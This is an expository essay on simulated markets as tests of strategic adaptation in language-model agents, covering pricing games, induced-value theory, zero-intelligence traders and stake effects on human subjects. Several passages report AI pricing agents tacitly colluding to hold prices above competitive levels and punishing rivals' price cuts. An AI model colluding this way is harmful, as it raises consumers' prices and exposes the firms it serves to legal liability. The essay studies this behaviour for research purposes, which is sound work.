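# Simulated Markets as a Test of Strategic Adaptation in AI Agents, and the Limits of Simulated Stakes

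## How a simulated market tests strategy, and what counts as a stake

A simulated market is a computer program in which AI agents buy, sell, bargain or set prices under rules set by researchers. An AI agent here means a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that acts over many steps, using tools to do things such as send messages, place orders and change prices. Economists have long run market experiments on human volunteers and now run them on language models too, partly because firms have started using these models to set prices and there is still very little field data on what happens when many of them interact.

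*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, and suggests that riskier sectors may need to test agents in a sealed one first. Such a test can predict how agents will behave in the real economy only if they are responding to each other, rather than repeating a habit that looks like strategy. They must also behave the same way once a mistake costs somebody money.

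### What goes into the simulation

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built a simple simulated market from which later studies have borrowed. Two firms sell similar products for 300 periods. In each period, each firm's agent sets a price, and a formula calculates sales from the two prices. A firm sells less as its own price rises and more as its rival's price rises, and some customers buy from neither. The program then calculates the profits and starts the next period.

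The agent's only information is its prompt, the text that the program sends to the model. The prompt opens with an instruction to maximise the user's profit in the long run. It then gives the cost of a unit, a price ceiling that the agent should not exceed, and both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. Finally, it contains the agent's notes from the previous period and a request for an explanation, new notes and a price. Fish and colleagues do not tell the agent the demand formula or that its rival is also a machine. The agents can communicate only through the prices they set.

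Other simulations give the agents more to do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, has some agents act for invented customers and others for invented businesses, such as restaurants. An agent can search, send a message, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. The customer's agent doesn't know at the start which business can fill the order, and the business's agent doesn't know the customer's budget, so both have to ask. Pricing experiments usually measure profit, while Bansal and colleagues mainly measure how well the customers do.

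In the standard set-up, the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay the same for the whole run. The model keeps no memory between calls, so Fish and colleagues have each agent write notes to its successor. When an agent charges $1.60 one day and $1.80 the next, the same model has received different text. All adaptation happens through the context, meaning the instructions, history and notes the model is given in each call, and it is lost when the run ends.

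Adaptation through training, by contrast, changes the agent itself. Q-learning, which economists studied before language models, begins with no knowledge of the market and revises its estimate of what each price will earn as results come in. Researchers can also train a language model further before play begins, as in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which tests whether the retrained agents still collude in a two-seller pricing game. The survey *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes intermediate cases, in which traders build up a library of strategies as they go and can draw on it for later decisions.

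A population can even change while every model in it stays the same. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) puts 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, in the business of answering arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The copies differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each receives. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for an answer, and in some runs a wrong answer costs 500. New agents replace those that drop out, using altered versions of existing prompts. If such a population gets better at its job, it does so by losing its worse prompts, since no agent learns anything.

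### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

One small example can illustrate most of the vocabulary of market strategy. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $1 a unit. Every day, a hundred buyers all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. This is a strategic interaction, because the best price for one seller depends on what the other charges.

Suppose the sellers agree on $2. Each serves 50 buyers at a margin of $1 and earns $50 a day. But if one charges $1.99 while the other stays at $2, the cheaper seller gets all 100 buyers, makes 99 cents on each, and earns $99. A best response is the choice that earns the most given what the others are doing, and the best response to a price of $2 is $1.99. The other seller can then go to $1.98, and so on down to cost.

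When both sellers charge $1, they earn nothing, but neither can do better by changing only its own price, because a higher price loses every buyer and a lower one loses money on every sale. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the rest. (With prices in whole cents, $1.01 and $1.02 are also equilibria, but the profit is at most a dollar a day, so they make no real difference.) The agreed price of $2 is not an equilibrium if the sellers meet only once.

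Sellers rarely meet only once. In a repeated game they face each other day after day, and today's price can affect tomorrow's. Suppose each seller charges $2 until the other undercuts, and from then on charges $1 forever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Whether it holds the agreement together depends on patience, which they measure with a discount factor, δ: a dollar tomorrow is worth δ dollars today, for some δ between 0 and 1. The two options are then worth:

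Keeping the agreement: 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

Undercutting: 99 today, then nothing = 99

Keeping the agreement pays if 50 / (1 − δ) is at least 99, which means that δ must be at least 49/99, or about 0.495. With a discount factor of 0.9 the agreement is worth $500 and undercutting is foolish. With 0.4 it is worth about $83 and undercutting wins. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use the same trigger in their model of two sellers, and the general condition is:

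δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit from colluding) / (profit from undercutting − profit in a price war)

A threshold of 0.495 is very low. A seller would have to value tomorrow's dollar at less than 50 cents before undercutting made sense, and no ordinary business is that impatient from one day to the next. More sellers raise the threshold. If five share the hundred buyers at $2, each earns $20 a day while undercutting still earns $99, so the threshold becomes 79/99, or about 0.8.

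Patience makes the agreement possible but not inevitable, because charging $1 every day remains an equilibrium however patient the sellers are. We therefore can't predict from theory alone which of the two outcomes a given pair will reach, which is a good reason to run the experiment.

A known last day gives sellers a reason to undercut each other from the start. Suppose the market closes after ten days and both sellers know it. On day ten, neither can be punished later for undercutting, so both undercut. On day nine, both know that a price war will follow whatever they do, so they undercut then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to day one. Two sellers who ignored this argument would earn $500 each, while two who followed it would earn nothing. What a prompt discloses about the length of the run therefore affects which strategy makes sense.

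Collusion here means that rivals keep prices above the competitive level, either by explicit agreement or tacitly, through the threat of a price war. Two sellers who both charge $2 because neither has thought of charging less are bad for buyers, but they aren't colluding, because no agreement or threat keeps their prices up.

### Telling adaptation from its appearance

Two agents that both charge $2 for 300 days may be colluding, each deterred from undercutting by how the other would respond. Or each may have settled on a round number and would charge it against anyone. The price record looks the same either way. The two explanations are even harder to tell apart if both agents are copies of one model, since copies with the same habit will seem coordinated.

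Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, show that an agent can appear strategic without adapting to the risk it faces. Their game isn't a market, but the same reasoning applies. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p. Players in a group that pays nothing keep 40(1 − p) each on average, while those in a group that splits the target evenly keep 20 each for certain, so paying is worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half. Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid exactly its fair share in almost every seat. This is ideal at high risk, but the model did the same at a risk of 10%,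 where paying that much gives up nearly half of what the group could have kept on average.

Four checks can separate the two explanations.

The most direct test of adaptation is to replace the rivals. A seller who adapts should price differently against a rival who always charges $1.50 than against one who matches every cut. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted partners who always paid nothing, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group. With fixed partners, the best response can be calculated. The models played it exactly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it was the fair share that they tended to pay anyway. Partner type explained most of the variation in what four of the five models paid, so they did respond to their partners, but not in the way that would have earned them the most.

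*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) tests language models against a programmed rival in a market where firms choose how much to produce. The rival always plays its best response to the previous period. GPT-4's output settled near the Nash level in all three runs. This is encouraging, but a model that produced the Nash amount out of habit would also have passed, because the best response to the Nash amount is the Nash amount. To distinguish adaptation from habit, the test needs a replacement rival against which the Nash amount is not the best response.

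Another check is to force one seller to deviate mid-run. If the researcher makes it charge $1.99 for a day, a rival playing a grim trigger strategy drops to $1 and stays there, while a rival that charges $2 out of habit stays at $2 and sells nothing. The size of a price cut also helps show whether it is meant as punishment. A cut to $1.98 is profitable in itself, since it wins back every buyer and earns $98. A cut to 90 cents loses $10 a day and makes sense only as punishment. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, treats punishment that costs the punisher money as strong evidence of an attempt at tacit collusion, though it allows that less costly punishment may sometimes be enough to keep prices up.

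Unless researchers force an agent to deviate, it is hard to tell whether its behaviour caused another agent's response. Huynh and colleagues noticed that some models paid less in games where xAI's Grok 4.20 had opened generously, but they declined to call this a causal response because they had not randomised the openings. Simulations make it easy to force a deviation. Fish and colleagues could rewind a run to any period, change one thing and compare the next price, which no one can do with human subjects.

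Changing the payoffs tests whether the agent tracks what its actions earn. Small changes often reveal little, and the most informative ones make the habitual action pointless. If the cost of a unit rises to $2.10, a seller who still charges $2 is not pricing strategically. Huynh and colleagues did the equivalent by setting the risk of catastrophe to zero, so that paying into the pool protected nobody. Four of the five models still paid, averaging between 18 and 37 of their 40 units each. A strong dislike of risk could explain steady payments at every positive risk, but not payments when there was no risk.

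However, the original prompt never stated the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk, but both went back to paying the full fair share at a risk of 10%. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk. Several of the models could also identify the plan with the higher average payoff when asked separately, but their play hardly changed. These are cheap models that a firm might deploy in bulk, and two of them ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the finding may not apply to the most capable systems.

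Experimenters can also vary how much agents value future profit. Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and average prices did not change. This is weak evidence that patience doesn't matter, because a seller who values tomorrow's dollar at 99 cents obeys that instruction and, on the arithmetic above, still has good reason to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues varied the horizon more sharply and found that two patient agents ended up pricing about 22% above the competitive level, while two short-sighted agents priced roughly at it.

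The last check is to change only the wording, which should not affect an agent's behaviour. The cleanest case is multiplying every payoff by ten, which is like restating dollars as dimes and leaves the incentives the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. All five models it examined changed their behaviour with the scale. In the pricing experiment, two prompts that both asked for maximum long-run profit led to markedly different prices. One prompt mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, but agents given the other prompt also said this when Fish and colleagues asked them.

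If an agent fails the wording check, its price level under a single prompt reflects the prompt's wording as much as the model. The agent may still be responding to its rivals, but the wording effect is a baseline for judging that response. If rephrasing an instruction moves prices by 10%, a 5% change after a new rival enters is weak evidence that the agent is adapting.

### Three things called stakes

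Researchers also use the word "stakes" for three quite different things. A stated payoff is a score or sum of money given in the prompt that doesn't affect what the agent can do later. A persistent consequence, such as bankruptcy, carries forward in the simulation and limits the agent's later choices. Real stakes are gains or losses for people or firms outside the simulation.

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) compared stated payoffs with persistent consequences. Groups of four agents drew supplies from a shared store over eight periods. In one condition, the prompt described payoffs that had no effect. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 a period in running costs, and left the game for good if the reserve hit zero. Running costs totaled 160 units over the eight periods, so to survive, an agent had to draw 110 beyond its starting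 reserve, or 13.75 a period.

The consequences changed behaviour. When payoffs were only stated, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 17.7 units more in the final period than in the middle of the game, apparently following the last-day logic. When they had a reserve to protect, the increase was only 6 units. But between 22% and 32% of the agents, depending on the model, went bankrupt. The 13 of 60 Claude agents that went bankrupt had taken an average of 13.4 units a period, slightly less than they needed, although they could have taken more without making anyone worse off.

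The experiment's main weakness, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, is that the store always granted requests in full, so no agent's conduct affected another's. Consequences persisted, but what looked like a shared resource was four separate budgeting problems with no strategic interaction. The experiment also can't show that persistence itself changed the agents' answers, because the agents with a reserve received extra numbers to reason about, which alone might have had that effect. Downes and colleagues propose a control with the same arithmetic but no real removal.

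The control is needed because a consequence and a description of one can look alike to the model. *MemeEconomy* (2026) finds that a threat of removal from the simulation increases harmful conduct more than any other part of a high-pressure prompt. When the model makes its choice, such a threat is a sentence in the context, whether or not anyone will carry it out. A consequence is persistent because it changes the later prompts and the options they contain.

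The kinds of stake differ in who bears the loss. With a stated payoff, nobody does, though *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) varies who supposedly would. Its prompts say that the tokens a model wins will determine extra computing power, how strongly future responses are steered toward helpfulness, or a payment to a human at $10 a token. With a persistent consequence, the loss falls on an account that exists only until the run ends. With real money, it falls on the owner. If an agent misprices a shop's stock and loses $500, the owner is $500 poorer and the model's weights are unchanged. Legal responsibility also stays with people. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

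Downes and colleagues think this is a deep problem. They hold that cooperation and betrayal exist only between parties who have something to lose, and that a model trained to predict text has never had anything to lose, however good its imitation. Keppo and colleagues disagree about what counts as evidence. They think researchers should measure prices, because high prices hurt consumers whatever process produces them. For predicting what agents will do in a real market, Keppo and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. A model's conduct in a test carries over if the model takes the same actions when the money is real, whether or not it has interests of its own.

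Real money can still matter in other ways. Customers and rivals behave differently when they are spending their own money, and an owner who is losing money can rewrite the prompt or switch the agent off. The model's own output can differ only if its context differs, for example in a customer's odd request, a bank balance, or a sign that the market is simulated.

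## What paying people changed in laboratory markets

Economists faced both problems with human subjects long before language models existed. A student haggling over an imaginary good in a classroom may be trading shrewdly or calling out numbers more or less at random, and may behave differently when the profit is real money. Experimenters could at least address the second problem directly by paying the students.

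### Eleven buyers and eleven sellers

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Vernon Smith (1962) reported ten market experiments, most of them on undergraduates. Smith gave each buyer a card with the most that buyer could pay for one unit of a fictitious good, and each seller a card with the least that seller could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could call out a price at any moment. When someone on the other side accepted it, those two traders dropped out until the next period. Economists call this a double auction, because buyers and sellers both quote prices. A period lasted five to ten minutes, and then trading started again with the same cards.

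These were the cards in the first test:

| Position | Buyer's maximum | Seller's minimum | Joint gain if these two trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 |
| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 7 | $1.75 | $2.25 | −$0.50 |
| 8 to 11 | $1.50 down to $0.75 | $2.50 up to $3.25 | −$1.00 to −$2.50 |

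At a price of $2.50, eight sellers would sell but only four buyers would buy. At $2.00, six would buy and six would sell, so theory predicts six trades at $2.00. The most the group can gain is $7.50, the sum of the positive entries in the last column. Efficiency is the share of that $7.50 that the traders realise. The price of a trade doesn't affect efficiency. If the first buyer and the first seller trade at $2.00, each gains $1.25. If they trade at $2.90, the buyer gains $0.35 and the seller $2.15, but the total is still $2.50.

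The cards do not guarantee the efficient result. As Smith pointed out, the $3.25 buyer could trade with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on down the list. All twenty-two people would then trade, for a total gain of zero.

The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $1.86 in the second, then stayed within three cents of $2.00 for the last three. In the fourth period, however, seven units changed hands because one buyer and one seller whom a price of $2.00 should have excluded both traded. That cost the group at least 50 cents, so efficiency was 93% or less.

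Smith did not pay the students in these tests but thought they tried hard anyway. In eight of the ten tests, prices moved strongly toward the predicted level. One of the exceptions, the fourth test, provides the best early evidence that money matters. Every seller's card listed $3.10, so sellers would make no profit at the predicted price. The price settled about 20 cents above the predicted level and stayed there even after Smith reduced demand. He later repeated the design with cash, paying traders their profits plus five cents for each trade. The market reached equilibrium by the second period, and every trade in the third was at $3.10.

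Smith reported this single repetition in a footnote, and it changed two things at once. The five cents may account for most of the effect, since a seller at $3.10 now earned a nickel instead of nothing. Still, the result suggests that make-believe profit motivates traders least when they have almost nothing to gain.

### Why a payment can stand in for a preference

Smith turned the practice into a theory, which he called induced value, in *Experimental economics* (1976). To test a prediction about supply and demand, an experimenter has to know what the traders want, which can't be observed directly. The experimenter solves this by buying the imaginary good back from them at a set price.

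Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the derivation. Let R(q) be the total cash that the experimenter will hand a buyer for q units. At a price of p per unit, the buyer keeps R(q) − pq. Let U be the buyer's utility for money, meaning how much satisfaction a given sum brings. The buyer chooses q to maximise

U[R(q) − pq]

and at the best choice the derivative is zero:

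U′ × [R′(q) − p] = 0

As long as more money is always better, U′ is positive, so the other factor must be zero and R′(q) = p. This condition doesn't depend on the unknown U, so the experimenter in effect sets the buyer's demand curve by choosing how much to pay for each unit. Suppose the experimenter will pay $3.00 for a buyer's first unit and $2.40 for the second. The buyer should take one unit at a price of $2.50 and two at $2.30, whether $3 is lunch money or a day's wages to that person.

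The argument needs several conditions, which Smith set out in full in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), restate them. Nonsatiation means that people always prefer more of the reward to less. Saliency means that the reward depends on what people do, and that they understand how. A fee for showing up isn't salient, because the subject gets it regardless. Dominance means that the reward outweighs everything else the subject might care about in the experiment, including the effort of thinking, so experimenters often add a small commission for each trade, like Smith's nickel. Smith also asked for privacy, meaning that subjects should see only their own payoffs, so that envy and kindness affect their choices less.

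Smith allowed in his 1980 chapter that experiments could work without payment, because people can attach a "game value" to make-believe profit. The condition was that more of this profit always be worth more to them. But he expected results from role-playing to depend more on who ran the experiment, who took part and how hard the task was.

Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, counts the adequacy of the payoffs among the background assumptions behind any experimental test. Unless that assumption is settled, defenders of a theory can always answer a failed prediction by saying that the subjects didn't have enough at stake.

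### Traders that bid at random

Smith's markets came close to the theoretical prediction with a few dozen traders who knew only their own cards. Gode and Sunder (1993) tested whether this result depended on clever traders by replacing them with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers. The programs had no memory, no goal and no representation of the other traders. One version could quote any price, while the other could not buy for more than the good was worth to it or sell for less than its cost. With only that restriction, efficiency came close to 100 percent, about what human traders achieve.

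Smith's cards help explain how this can happen. Suppose each buyer picks a bid at random between zero and the number on its card. The $3.25 buyer will bid above $2.00 about 38% of the time, the $2.25 buyer 11% of the time, and the $1.75 buyer never. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to get it, although none of them is trying to. The remaining mistakes are also small. If the $1.75 buyer gets a unit in place of the $2.00 buyer, the group loses 25 cents out of $7.50, or about 3%.

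An efficient outcome is therefore not evidence that the traders are strategic. If a market of AI agents captures 98% of the possible gains, the agents may be closely tracking each other's behavior, or they may be following an instruction not to trade at a loss. A researcher who wants to infer strategy from that result would at least have to show that random bidders do worse under the same rules.

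Gode and Sunder concluded more broadly that a double auction's efficiency comes mostly from its structure, not from the traders' motives or intelligence. Gode, Spear and Sunder, in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, extended the result to an economy in which traders exchange two goods. The rules did matter in Smith's eighth test. When he let only the sellers quote prices, prices soon fell below the predicted level and stayed there until he let the buyers quote too.

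Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject the larger conclusion on two grounds. First, they object to Gode and Sunder's description of the restriction as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A budget constraint stops a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but Gode and Sunder's restriction stops her from bidding more than the good is worth to her. No market organiser could enforce that without knowing everyone's private values. The restriction is instead a rule of conduct for the trader, who refuses any deal that would leave it worse off. Random traders without this rule did not reach efficient outcomes, so efficiency did require some rationality from the traders.

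The other objection concerns prices. Gjerstad and Shachat simulated 150 periods of random trading and compared them with periods in which people traded. The median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the random traders and 1.70 for the humans. It was 1.74 in a third set of markets, where simulated traders estimated from past trades which offers others would accept. Random bidders can thus get the goods to the right people while prices vary widely, but stable prices seem to require some learning.

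Even the efficiency result depends on the details of the market. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates it and traces it to a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops the assumption that traders draw new random prices after each deal, and finds that refusing bad deals is then no longer enough for efficiency. Learning slightly reduced efficiency under the original assumption, but raises it sharply when that assumption is dropped. An abstract in *ZIMI2* (2021), the programme of a conference on such minimal traders, reports that the random-bidding model also fails to explain how people behaved in a large set of classroom auctions.

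I think Gjerstad and Shachat are right on both points, but neither point makes efficiency a sign of strategy. A trader can refuse losing deals just by comparing two numbers, without taking any notice of its rivals.

Other market results do depend on how clever the traders are, a distinction Sunder (2022) also draws in *Importance of Being Intelligent*. These include price stability and what happens when conditions keep changing. In two experiments from Smith's 1980 chapter, paid subjects traded while demand rose each period. Prices began at or below the theoretical level and eventually overshot it, apparently because sellers had come to expect increases and buyers accepted them. In the fifth period of one experiment, only one trade took place below the theoretical price. Random bidders cannot form such expectations because they have no memory. This departure from equilibrium is better evidence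 that traders were responding to the market than a perfect score would have been.

### What larger stakes did to people

Larger payments might change people's behavior more than smaller ones do. The evidence looks contradictory unless we separate the effects on how hard people try, how much risk they take and how they treat each other.

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much subjects could earn from their performance. The most common result was no change in average performance, though payment often made results less variable. Money helped most in tasks where extra effort improves performance, such as remembering items or doing dull clerical work. It helped little when people lacked the necessary skill. Camerer and Hogarth found no replicated case in which higher pay alone eliminated violations of rational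 choice.

*Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reason better when far more money is at stake than in a typical laboratory experiment. The participants were 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some earned nothing for a correct answer, some could earn a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn a hundred times that payment, which was more than a month's income. The tasks tested for four well-known errors, including ignoring base rates and giving the intuitive but wrong answer to a trick question. With the highest stakes, students took 40% longer to respond, but their answers improved slightly or not at all, so a lack of effort does not explain most of their errors.

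Stakes had a much larger effect on risk-taking. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, asked people to make ten choices between two gambles. The safer gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. The safer gamble pays more on average until that chance reaches about 45%, so somebody who cares only about the average payoff should choose it four times and then switch.

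With these prizes, people chose the safe option about five times on average. Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90, raising the top prize from $3.85 to as much as $346.50. When the larger prizes were hypothetical, subjects took about the same risks as before, averaging between 4.9 and 5.3 safe choices. When the prizes were real, subjects became much more careful, and the average rose to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2 respectively.

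Everyone in the original experiment faced the gambles in the same order, with the small real prizes first. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) showed that this order could account for part of the increase in caution. Holt and Laury ran new sessions without this problem and still found that caution grew as real prizes got larger, but not as imaginary ones did. The finding therefore seems to hold, though the size of the original effect is less certain.

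People also tend to be less generous when giving costs them money. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, found that dictators kept more for themselves when the money was real. Payment made little difference to offers in an ultimatum game, where the second player can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. Proposers in that game may offer an even split as much to avoid a refusal as to be generous.

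Refusing an offer also costs the responder money, and *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) made that cost very high. Pairs in villages in northeast India divided sums ranging from 20 rupees, less than two hours' pay, to 20,000 rupees, about 200 days' pay. Earlier experiments had produced few low offers, so the instructions pointed out to proposers that a responder who wanted money should accept any positive amount. Rejecting a 10% offer to punish the proposer would cost a responder 2 rupees at the smallest stakes and 2,000 rupees, about 20 days' pay, at the largest. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject the same percentage, and at the highest stakes almost nobody did.

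The villagers may have resented the low offers just as much at both levels. The result matters for markets because tacit collusion depends on sellers willing to lose money to punish a price cut. A simulation with nothing at stake could therefore overstate how readily people would start a price war.

### An instruction in place of a payment

An experimenter can't pay a language model in Smith's sense, because the model keeps no money between runs and has nothing to spend it on. The experimenter can only instruct the model, in the prompt, to maximise profit, and we can ask which of Smith's conditions that instruction meets.

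Saliency and privacy are fairly easy to achieve with AI agents. A program can make every figure in an agent's account depend on the agent's actions, and it can hide rivals' accounts completely. If anything, this gives the experimenter more control than in a classroom, where students can see each other's faces.

An AI agent can satisfy nonsatiation even if it doesn't want anything, because the derivation above requires only that the buyer choose more reward over less. An agent that reliably does this because it was prompted to will produce the same demand curve as a paid student. Smith made the same point about game value.

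The derivation also assumes that the buyer knows the outcome of each choice. Under risk, the shape of U matters again, because two people who both prefer more money can choose different gambles if one is more cautious. An instruction to maximise profit defines what counts as a gain, but not how much of it an agent should give up for safety. This may be why, in the catastrophe game of Huynh and colleagues, two models still paid their full share at a risk of 10% after the prompt stated that only their own cash mattered.

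Dominance is the hardest condition to meet with AI models. A student may be bored or want to be nice, but the experimenter can raise the pay until profit matters more. A model may have habits from its training, such as splitting things evenly or choosing round numbers, that compete with the instruction in much the same way. The experimenter can write a larger number in the prompt, and models do react to it, but they aren't paid more. In Nairobi, money led people to think longer. Researchers can get longer thinking from a model without payment by letting it reason step by step before it answers.

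There is a good argument that none of this matters much. A firm that puts an AI agent in charge of its prices will not pay the agent either. It will write an instruction, probably one much like the researcher's. Smith's unpaid students lacked an incentive that traders outside the classroom have. On this view, an agent in a simulated market already has the same kind of incentive as an agent in a shop, so its instruction doesn't have to imitate payment.

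This seems right about the agent's motive, but an instruction determines behaviour less precisely than a payment schedule does. In Smith's theory, two descriptions of the same cash schedule should produce the same demand. Yet prices differed between the two profit-maximising prompts Fish and colleagues tried. That is the kind of instability Smith expected from role-playing. It also complicates comparisons of AI and human traders in asset markets, where only the humans keep their winnings.

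An instruction is therefore probably good enough for comparisons within one prompt, such as whether an agent raises its price when its costs rise. It is a poor basis for predicting the price itself, unless the firm will use the same wording. When an agent fails to adapt at all, the instruction may have been too weak or too vague, just as inadequate payoffs have long been offered as an explanation when people fail to adapt. An experimenter who suspects that students aren't trying can double their pay. With a model, the nearest equivalent is to rewrite the instruction several ways and see whether the failure persists.

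## Sellers that set prices against each other

As in Smith's classroom, a researcher who sets up a pricing market with two sellers knows in advance what competition should produce. The researcher can also calculate what the sellers would charge if they acted as a single firm, and can compare any price they settle on with these two benchmarks. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) made one such market the standard test, with Q-learning algorithms as the sellers. Fish and colleagues later used language models in the same market.

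The sellers interact strategically, but their stakes are only stated payoffs, so a seller that loses money in one period can still charge any price in the next.

### The demand formula and the two benchmark prices

In the example with a hundred buyers, everyone went to the cheaper seller. Calvano and his co-authors use a gentler rule, logit demand, in which a lower price attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is:

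q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here a is the appeal of each product, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the two products seem to buyers. A larger μ makes customers less likely to switch for a better price. The standard values are a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, and each unit costs the seller $1.

Seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. If it raises its price slightly, it earns more on each sale but loses customers at a rate of q₁(1 − q₁)/μ. The gain and the loss balance when:

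(p₁ − 1)(1 − q₁) = μ

When both sellers satisfy this condition, both charge about $1.47, which is the competitive price, or the Nash equilibrium when sellers set prices only once. A monopolist that owned both products would raise both prices together, because it would still make the sale if a customer switched from one to the other. Its condition is (p − 1)(1 − 2q) = μ, where q is the sales of each product, and this gives a price of about $1.92.

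For every 100 potential customers, the results are:

| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's sales | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $1.47 | $1.47 | 47.1 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.92 | $1.92 | 36.5 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| Seller undercuts the monopoly price | $1.66 | $1.92 | 62.4 | $41.17 | $19.99 |

Undercutting therefore earns a seller $7.42 more that day. Reasonably patient sellers could still sustain the monopoly price, because the grim-trigger formula requires a discount factor of at least 7.42/18.88, or about 0.39.

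Calvano and his co-authors summarise a run with a profit-gain index, which *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also uses for language models:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means that the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means that they earned as much as a monopolist. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each seller earned $27.19 on average over the last 50 periods. The index is:

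(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 / 11.46 ≈ 0.43

The average price in those runs was $1.79, 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charged $1.79 would score about 0.89 on the profit index, so prices must have varied a lot around the average. An index based on prices also has a serious flaw, because it keeps rising when sellers charge more than $1.92, even though this lowers their own profits.

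### Making one seller cheat

Neither index can show why prices are high. Calvano and his co-authors therefore tested what would happen if one of their algorithms cheated.

To run the test, the researcher waits until prices have settled, then takes control of one seller for a single period and cuts its price to the best response to its rival's price, which is the most profitable way to cheat. The seller's own algorithm then takes over again, and the researcher records both prices over the following periods. The researcher then compares that seller's total profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

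Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated this with fresh Q-learning algorithms, trained for 2.5 million periods. Their profit index reached 0.86. When one seller cut its price, the other responded in the next period with a cut about 1.3 times as large, and the first seller ended up worse off. Prices then climb back. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), learning algorithms with short memories match each other's price after one period of punishment, then repeatedly raise it slightly together until they reach the old level.

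A seller's response to a rival's price cut is much better evidence of strategy than a high price, as another of Tran and Yu's experiments shows. They trained copies of a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival. One rival always copied the model's last price, and the model learned to keep its price high. The other kept undercutting, and the model learned to match the cuts. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about $2 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so their price records looked the same. But when one seller in each pair was forced to cut its price by 10%, the rival in the first pair did not react, and the seller that cut its price gained. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut in full, and the seller that cut its price lost. Only the second pair responded in a way that would discourage undercutting,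 and that result appeared in just four of nine training runs.

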